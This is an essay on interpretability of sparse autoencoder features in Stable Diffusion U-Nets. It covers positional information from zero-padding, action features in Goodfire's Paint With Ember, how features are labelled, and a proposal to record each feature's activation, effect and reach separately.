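Although SDXL's U-Net has no positional encoding, linear classifiers, known as probes, can predict the row and column of the vectors entering each block. On vectors not seen in training, Surkov and colleagues' probes were 97.9 percent accurate for down.2.1, 98.5 for mid.0, 99.4 for up.0.0 and 95.6 for up.0.1. A random guess at the row would be right about 6 percent of the time. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (Loos and Linhardt, 2025) reports accuracies above 90 percent in the coarser blocks of three other Stable Diffusion models.

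*Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (2024) seems to disagree, describing positional information as negligible in most activations of the U-Net's attention modules. Both findings could be right. The paper's example is cross-attention queries, where it finds no perceivable positional information, while the probes use the vectors entering whole blocks. A trained probe can also detect a signal too faint to see in a plot.

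### Where the position signal comes from

The likely source is zero-padding. At the edge of the grid, a convolution's window extends beyond the last position, and the network fills the missing places with zeros. Vectors near the edge therefore differ from those in the middle, and later convolutions spread this difference inwards. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that position was much harder to recover from an image classifier without this padding.

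Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*. They trained a linear layer to predict coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1, from the U-Net's last feature map at the first denoising step. The mean squared error was 0.006 with zero-padding, 0.033 with circular padding (which joins opposite edges of the grid), and 0.077 for random features. These are typical errors of about 8, 18 and 28 percent of the picture's width. The main figures come from one picture of a smiling girl, and the error is the training error at the end of training, so the layer could have learned some positions from her face. By the last of 50 steps, the two kinds of padding gave the same error, which fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the layout settles early.

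The researchers also intervened on the position signal by inserting strips of zeros inside the grid, so that the convolutions met an edge in the middle of the picture. Although the strips were narrow, whole regions with zeros below them became land or ocean, and whole regions with zeros above them became sky. The strips also stop convolutions from carrying content across them, which may partly explain why the regions looked like separate pictures. But the layout no longer made sense when Zhou and colleagues instead replaced the zero-padding at the border with three other kinds of padding, and those runs had no strips.

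The generator therefore uses position information, but it may not do so through features 770 and 6214. The corner and edge features that Tinaz and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared at both the first and the last step. An autoencoder may learn such features only because they reduce its reconstruction error. This is plausible for corners, which occur in every picture. Features in the Paint With Ember autoencoder are active at an average of 0.25 positions per picture. A feature that is active in all four corners of every picture is active sixteen times as often, so learning it can reduce the error in many pictures.

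Loos and Linhardt compared vectors for the same parts of a photograph when those parts were at the corners of the input and when they were further in. In several layers, the vectors were more similar to each other when they came from the corners. The study does not establish whether this similarity affects generation, so a corner feature could describe the activations accurately but have little influence on the picture.

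The same study found another kind of activation that may not describe its own location. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, about a quarter of the images had small groups of unusually long vectors, mostly two positions by two. Their locations varied between images and denoising steps. The authors suggest that these vectors might store information about the whole image. If so, a feature active there could have a small, bright heatmap but represent something about the entire scene.

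### Fighting, hugging and hands on the face

Goodfire also found features for actions and relations: "opening one's mouth" (7446), "putting hands on one's face in distress" (4045), "hugging" (4071) and "squaring up to fight" (9820). When a user paints the fighting feature in the space between two animals, the animals turn to face each other and bare their teeth. If the brush covers only the gap, these changes appear outside the intervention mask.

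Part of this has ordinary explanations. The grid is coarse, so a brush stroke between two animals standing close together may also cover their muzzles. Features in the down.2.1 block also tend to change the picture almost as much outside their active area as inside it. The more interesting result is that both animals change in a way that fits a fight.

A good control would be to paint the hugging feature in the same gap at the same strength. If the animals embrace, the kind of change depends on the feature, and the block's general sensitivity can't explain it. The experimenter could also remove one animal and paint the fighting feature beside the other. If the remaining animal snarls just as much, the feature may represent aggression more than a relation between two subjects. If an opponent appears, that would be evidence that the feature represents the relation.

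The distress feature adapts to the subject it is applied to. A monkey touches its face with its own paws, not human hands, and a Minecraft figure uses its block-shaped arms. The doors in the church GAN similarly suited their walls.

Features for actions can also produce a large effect map because a single change of pose alters several parts of the picture. If a monkey raises a paw to its face, the picture changes at the face, along the arm and where the paw used to be. An experimenter who measured only the change outside the painted area would count the arm as spread, along with any unrelated change to the trees behind the monkey. Measuring the change on the animal and on the background separately would distinguish the change of pose from the change to the trees.

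Some of these features can act without a subject. A user can paint the mouth feature on its own and get a disembodied open mouth, so applying its direction can produce an object at that location. We therefore shouldn't assume that every feature for an action works by changing the image somewhere else.

Other generators may not represent relations in the same way. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch to draw two objects in the arrangement a prompt described. With random text embeddings, two cross-attention heads separately read the relation and the attributes of the objects. With T5, a pretrained text encoder, the model read both from a single text token. All the models learned the task almost perfectly, so success at drawing a relation reveals little about how the generator represents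 it.

### Predictions for the four runs

The results in the table are predictions, not measurements. They are likely if feature 6214 marks the top edge and feature 9820 represents a fight between two subjects.

| Intervention | Top-border feature | Fighting feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate where active | Little change, since other position information remains | The animals remain but look less hostile |
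| Add where active | Little change, or different framing | The fight looks fiercer |
| Add where inactive | The layout changes beyond the painted row | Two nearby animals start to fight; an empty scene changes little |
| Add everywhere | No clear prediction | Animals across the picture may fight, with no untouched area left |

The most useful test of the top-border feature is to add it along a row in the middle of the grid. If the feature draws sky, sky should appear along that row. If it marks an edge, the generator might rearrange everything below the row as if the picture started there, as in the padding experiment. If the feature only helps reduce the autoencoder's error, adding it should have no more effect than adding a random direction of equal length. The feature might need a higher strength than the padding experiment suggests, because the strips of zeros act in the convolutions,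 while the program adds the feature in only one block.

Ablation is a weaker test here because it removes only what down.2.1 adds to the position signal. The vectors entering the block already contain their coordinates, and later convolutions add more position information through their own padding. Goodfire's work on factors hints that little would change. The factoring method often devoted whole factors to position features, which appeared as stripes along the borders, so the researchers removed these features before computing the factors. Factors fitted this way should give position features no weight, so a picture rebuilt from them would lack those features. The researchers noticed no effect on the output, but they don't report a measurement.

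Adding the top-border feature everywhere marks all 256 positions as the top edge, which never happens in a normal picture. The Paint With Ember feature icons are made this way, by adding a feature at every position with an empty prompt. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* credits the technique to Surkov and colleagues. For position features, the icons are often uninterpretable or misleading.

Surkov and colleagues changed the strength of feature 1604 in up.0.0, which is active on the right part of the image and seems to mark that position. They list it among the features that did not have the expected effect. But if a feature only marks the right-hand side, it is hard to say what strengthening it should do to the picture.

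If adding the top-border feature in the middle doesn't change the picture, an experimenter could run the coordinate probe for mid.0 on the vectors entering that block. If the probe now placed the middle row at the top, the feature would have altered the position signal, even if later layers corrected it. If the probe still gave the right row, the feature probably contributes little to that signal.

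### Why the demonstrations are not yet a test

The Paint With Ember examples are Goodfire's demonstrations of its own tool. The company doesn't report how often two animals fight after such an edit, how much the rest of the picture changes, or what another feature does in the same place. The examples are good evidence that these effects can occur, but not that they are typical.

The public version of the tool also avoids conflicts between the prompt and the painted activations, which the full test has to deal with. Earlier versions accepted free prompts, but these interacted with the painted activations in unintuitive ways, especially when the two conflicted. After user testing, the company limited the prompt to style because users enjoyed the tool more that way. The public version therefore doesn't combine the fighting feature with a prompt for two sleeping dogs. With such a prompt, cross-attention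 in later blocks could weaken the feature's effect or restore the original scene.

Goodfire has released the autoencoder, so other researchers could generate the same canvas from the same noise, with and without the fighting feature in the gap, and publish the effect map. Repeating this with a neutral prompt and a conflicting one would show how much the result depends on the text.

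## What the tests imply for feature labels

An autoencoder gives each feature only a number, so researchers add labels such as "tiger texture" or "squaring up to fight". They often base a label only on where the feature is active, but people tend to read it as a description of what the feature does. A feature can change the picture far outside the area where it is active, so a label that correctly describes the pictures that activate it can still mislead someone who wants to edit with it.

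### Four ways to name a feature

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to label the features of down.2.1. For each feature, they gave it five unrelated pictures for comparison, a series of pictures in which the feature was increasingly active, and the five in which it was most active. One passage in the paper gives the total as 14 pictures, but the prompt describes 19. Each activating picture came with a copy in which a white mask hid the areas where the feature was weak or inactive. GPT-4o then had to say in at most 15 words what these pictures had in common. Its captions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and "Handling or manipulating various objects". The masks help when a feature is active on a small detail, but using them assumes that what the feature represents is visible where it is active.

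Tinaz and colleagues object to captions of this kind because language models can misjudge spatial relations, report objects that aren't there and react to the wording of the prompt, and because running them on many pictures costs too much. Their method uses image-recognition models on pictures from 40,000 prompts. One model lists the objects in each picture, another locates them and a third outlines them. The method then rescales a feature's activation map to the range 0 to 1 and keeps the positions above 0.1. If the intersection over union of this region and an object's outline exceeds 0.5, the method adds the object's name to the feature's list. One feature's list includes "grass", "lawn", "football field" and "golf course".

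This rule depends heavily on size. A feature active only on a dog's nose might cover 5 percent of the dog, which gives an overlap score of 0.05, so "dog" is left off its list. For a feature that is active everywhere, the score equals the share of the picture the object covers, so only objects that fill more than half the picture can qualify. In the bottleneck, where one grid position corresponds to 64 by 64 pixels, an object smaller than half that area can't reach 0.5 even if the feature marks exactly the right position. The method therefore works best for medium-sized and large objects that a feature covers completely. To find style features, Tinaz and colleagues also looked at the pictures that activated each feature most.

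*D-Scope* doesn't write labels at all. For each feature, it finds the position of strongest activation in each picture and cuts out a patch of the picture around it. It keeps the patches from the 64 pictures with the highest values, and SigLIP 2 turns each patch into a vector. The feature's entry in the index is a weighted average of these vectors:

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\Big).$$

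Here $P_{ij}$ is patch $j$ of feature $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the activation there, $E_V$ is the SigLIP 2 image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length 1. SigLIP 2 also turns text into vectors of the same kind, so a user can type "red dress" and get the feature whose average is closest to the vector for that text.

Each picture contributes only one patch, so the average doesn't directly show how large the active area is. If one feature is active on a whole sky and another only along the edge of a cloud, but both peak at the cloud's edge, their entries could be almost identical. Features that are active in fewer than 64 of the sampled pictures get no entry. In one extreme case, only 0.5 percent of the features sampled from an autoencoder for Nitro-1-PixArt qualified, even though the autoencoder reconstructed its layer almost perfectly.

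Goodfire labels each feature from pictures generated with that feature added. SDXL Turbo makes three pictures from an empty prompt, each with different noise, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a vision-language model, writes one label for all three. Goodfire doesn't mention a mask, so it presumably adds the feature at every position.

Testing a feature with an empty prompt works well if the feature produces something recognisable on its own, like the down.2.1 autoencoder's features for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. It works less well for an interaction such as hugging, because the prompt provides no subjects to interact.

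| Method | Evidence | Form of the label | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | Pictures with inactive areas hidden | A phrase of up to 15 words | What is visible in the active area |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Outlines of objects | A list of objects | Objects that match the active area |
| *D-Scope* | The patch around the strongest activation in 64 pictures | A vector to compare with a text | What is visible at the peak |
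| Goodfire | Three pictures made with the feature | A short label | What the feature produces when applied everywhere |

None of these methods records where the picture changes when someone adds the feature at a few positions. The masked pictures, object outlines and patches come from unedited pictures, and Goodfire's pictures have no untouched area to compare with.

The label for a feature that is active only in the four corners would depend heavily on the labeling method. Goodfire says its labels for position features are often uninterpretable or misleading, because a picture can't easily represent the idea of a boundary. GPT-4o would probably do better with masked pictures, since the same four corners would be visible in each one and the prompt mentions that a feature can represent a place in the image. Object matching would probably produce no label, because few objects have that shape.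 *D-Scope*'s method would average whatever was in the corners, so a search for "sky" or "wall" might find the feature by accident.

### How well the captions match

Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well their captions matched pictures. The captions scored 0.21 on average against pictures that strongly activated the feature, and 0.12 against random pictures. As an upper bound, they scored the captions against pictures generated from them, which gave 0.25. The score for activating pictures is about 70 percent of the way from the random score to the upper bound, which is good evidence that the captions describe those pictures.

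Surkov and colleagues also compared each caption with the picture that its feature produced from an empty prompt. The average score was 0.19, almost as high as for the activating pictures, even though GPT-4o had never received these steered pictures. They take this as a sign that the features have strong causal effects.

That is probably right for many features, but the figure of 0.19 lacks a suitable baseline. The 0.12 comes from ordinary pictures, and steered pictures with an empty prompt may look quite different. A better baseline would pair each caption with the steered picture of another feature. If these mismatched pairs averaged 0.13, the captions would clearly predict what the features produce, but if they averaged 0.18, the captions would predict very little. The scores also vary between features, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If they follow a bell curve, about one feature in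 six scores below 0.15.

The researchers also checked whether features are active in pictures that match their captions. For each caption, they found the 100 most similar prompts in a large collection and generated pictures from them. The feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of these pictures on average, against 6 percent for the random baseline. It covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40 percent of them, and more than three tenths in 27 percent. Some of the misses may have occurred because SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what the prompt describes.

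These checks cover only down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues found the captions for other blocks unsatisfactory, which they connect with the subtler effects of those blocks' features. But GPT-4o received only unedited pictures, so the size of a feature's effect can't directly explain a poor caption.

Pictures that activated the same feature had similar amounts in common in all four blocks. Their CLIP similarity was 0.76 in down.2.1, 0.70 in mid.0, 0.74 in up.0.0 and 0.73 in up.0.1, compared with 0.57 for random pictures. Only one block had usable automatic captions. A more likely reason than the pictures having less in common in the other blocks is that the common element there is harder to name, such as a kind of shadow or the left part of a face. The block with usable captions is also the one where the change outside the active area is closest to the change inside it.

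### When the strongest activation is in the wrong place

Masked pictures and patches can mislead even about what activates a feature. The generator's layers mix information from across the picture before the encoder runs, so the content that triggers a feature may be outside the patch where it activates. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, measured how often this happens in a vision encoder from the CLIP family. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million image patches. They then traced a given activation back through the network to estimate how much each input patch contributed to it.

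One feature, labeled "Despair", is most active on a patch of floor in the background. The tracing method attributes this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature is active only when there is also a frowning face. Someone who saw only where the feature is most active would try to explain it by the floor. Another feature seems to respond to an open mouth but also needs eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" is a better label.

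To test the tracing method, Han and colleagues started with a blank picture and restored the original patches one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. They ranked the patches either by estimated contribution or by the feature's activation in each patch. Ranking by contribution restored the activation faster across the layers, with a modest advantage even for features whose active area matched their meaning. A mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the encoder's normal input, but this applies to both rankings.

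The researchers also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose strongest patches were in a different place from the patches that caused the activation. These were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14 percent. With only 100 features per layer, the true share at layer 22 could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent from sampling error alone. The judgements are also subjective, as they acknowledge. Even at layer 22, the two locations matched for most features, so the strongest patch is usually a reasonable place to look for the cause of the activation.

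This percentage may not apply to image generators. A generator starts from noise and a prompt, so researchers can't trace an activation back to an input picture. They would have to trace it to the words of the prompt and to vectors at other grid positions in earlier layers. But the same mixing occurs in generators, so labels based on the brightest patch carry a similar risk.

Tracing also shows only what led to the activation. We can know that the pills triggered the "Despair" feature without knowing what adding the feature to another picture would change.

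### Features that detect and features that produce

Research on language models draws a similar distinction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) divided features into input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. A search based only on activation can miss a feature that would produce the desired output.

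The pavilion feature of SDXL Turbo looks like an input feature in this sense, because changing its strength didn't have the expected effect. The label "pavilion" describes well what the feature detects, but it is a poor description of how the feature affects the image.

What activates a feature is still useful evidence of its effect. *D-Scope* chooses features entirely by what activates them, and with every autoencoder it tested, those features on average moved the object towards the requested appearance. This would not have worked if what activates a feature were unrelated to what it produces. The change outside the object was less predictable, so *D-Scope* treats what a feature means and how local its effect is as related but separate properties.

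A feature's effect can also depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues measured this in the language model Gemma-2-2B by removing each feature in many different prompts and comparing how the model's scores for the next word changed. The changes rarely followed one shared direction. Features connected with stable facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had organised effects, though these usually varied along several directions. Features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had mostly scattered effects.

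These results are about words, and no one has shown that image features divide in the same way, but there are similar cases. The distress feature in Paint With Ember adapts to each subject, so a label that described its effect on only one subject would be too narrow. A texture feature may behave more consistently, because stripes look similar on many surfaces.

### Separate entries for activation, effect and reach

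A feature's label needs to state at least three things, namely where the feature is active, what it changes, and how far the change spreads. The encoder's weights determine where it is active. What it changes depends on the decoder direction and on how later layers use it. How far the change spreads also depends on the block, the generator and the number of denoising steps. Because different parts of the system determine these three things, knowing one isn't enough to infer the others.

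In some experiments, one entry changed while another stayed much the same. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, features labeled "cartoon" changed the layout in the early steps and the style in the middle steps. The features in *D-Scope* changed the surroundings more in the SANA teacher than in SANA-Sprint. A label with only "cartoon" or "red cloth" in it cannot record these differences.

The effect entry should also cover both adding and removing the feature. Surkov and colleagues found that strengthening and weakening an up.0.1 feature often had opposite results. The two directions gave blue and orange for feature 3936, and light and shadow for feature 500. Labelling feature 3936 "orange" would leave out its blue effect.

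A label with three entries can still have a short name that is easy to search for and remember, with the entries listed under it for anyone who wants to use the feature. The name should make clear what kind of evidence it rests on, for example "active on tigers" or "adds tiger stripes".

The number of pictures required is a more practical concern, since a dictionary has thousands of features. The four autoencoders for SDXL Turbo have 20,480 features between them. Suppose a researcher tests each feature in ten pictures, with four runs per picture: no change, the feature added at some positions, the feature removed where it is active, and a random direction of equal length. This would take 819,200 one-step pictures, fewer than the 1.5 million that Surkov and colleagues generated to collect training data. A program can measure the reach by comparing pixels. Describing the effect would still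 require a vision-language model or a person to compare the pictures, but a researcher could start with the features that people use.

### When a description of the activation is enough

A feature's effect and reach arguably don't matter for monitoring a generator, because a monitor only reads the feature's activation without changing it. If a feature is reliably active when a picture contains nudity, it can trigger an alarm even if changing the feature would do nothing. *D-Scope* gives an example of a single feature that identifies nudity in generated pictures. It describes this as a controlled demonstration and calls for further tests of false alarms and misses before wider use.

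The reply is correct for an alarm about the whole picture, whose accuracy depends on how often the feature is active when the content is present and when it is absent. In the caption checks, the average down.2.1 feature was inactive in 40 percent of the pictures generated from prompts like its caption. A monitor that relied on one such caption could therefore miss a lot, although a feature chosen for the task should do better than average.

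Monitoring sometimes requires a feature's label to be right about where something appears in an image, as well as whether it appears. This is the case when a program crops the active area and shows a human reviewer only that crop. With a feature like "Despair", the reviewer would see only a piece of floor, so the program should show the whole picture or first trace the activation to its cause.

A team that intervenes after an alarm also needs the other two entries. The team might suppress a feature because it detects horses well, then find that suppression strong enough to hide the horse also damages the picture, as often happened to Cassano and colleagues. Editing tools need these entries from the start, because a user who searches for "collar" and paints the feature onto a neck needs to know whether it will draw a collar and whether the face will change too.

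Goodfire's labels are closer to what such a user needs because they describe what features produce. But they come from pictures generated without a prompt, and a user of Paint With Ember usually paints part of a scene that already contains other things. The labels indicate what may appear, but not what will happen to the rest of the scene.

### An example: the tiger-texture feature

Surkov and colleagues call feature 4977 in up.0.1 "tiger texture". Three of the pictures that strongly activate it came from prompts for a white tiger in the snow, a bottle next to a tiger, and a mural of a tiger on a building. From this evidence alone, "tiger" would be a reasonable label. Object matching might well also give that label if the feature covered more than half of the animal.

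The researchers gave the feature a more specific name because they also used it for editing. When they painted it onto a pirate's face and a cat in the original SDXL, each took on a tiger's pattern, but no second animal appeared. Goodfire's method would probably lead to a label such as "striped fur", since features from this block tend to produce textures when the prompt is empty. "Tiger" could be correct for what activates the feature, and "striped fur" for what it adds. A tool that listed only "tiger" would mislead a user who wanted to put a tiger in an empty field.

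| Entry | What it could contain now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is active | On tigers, including painted ones | Strongly activating pictures from SDXL Turbo |
| What it changes | Adds a tiger's pattern to faces and fur | Painted edits in SDXL, judged by eye |
| How far the change reaches | Probably mostly the painted area | Averages for up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo, with no figure for this feature |

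The last entry is the weakest, because this feature could be well above or below the average for its block. The first two entries also come from different models. Features learned from SDXL Turbo work in SDXL, but their reach could differ there because SDXL uses many more steps. The steps also matter for the effect entry, because up.0.1 features start to work later in the process than down.2.1 features.

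To fill in the last entry, an experimenter could paint the feature onto one wall of a room in SDXL Turbo, at a strength no higher than its usual activation, and repeat this with several rooms and noise samples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mean change is 50 on the wall and 9 elsewhere, while random directions of the same length give 20 and 8. The entry could then read "Changes mainly the painted area; elsewhere, has about the same effect as a random direction."

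If the feature instead gave 50 and 25, with the same result for random directions, the experimenter would look at the effect map to see what had changed. Stripes on the other walls would mean the texture had spread. If the furniture had moved, the experimenter should record in the entry that the feature can disturb the layout, even though its heatmap marks only tigers and its most obvious effect is to add stripes.
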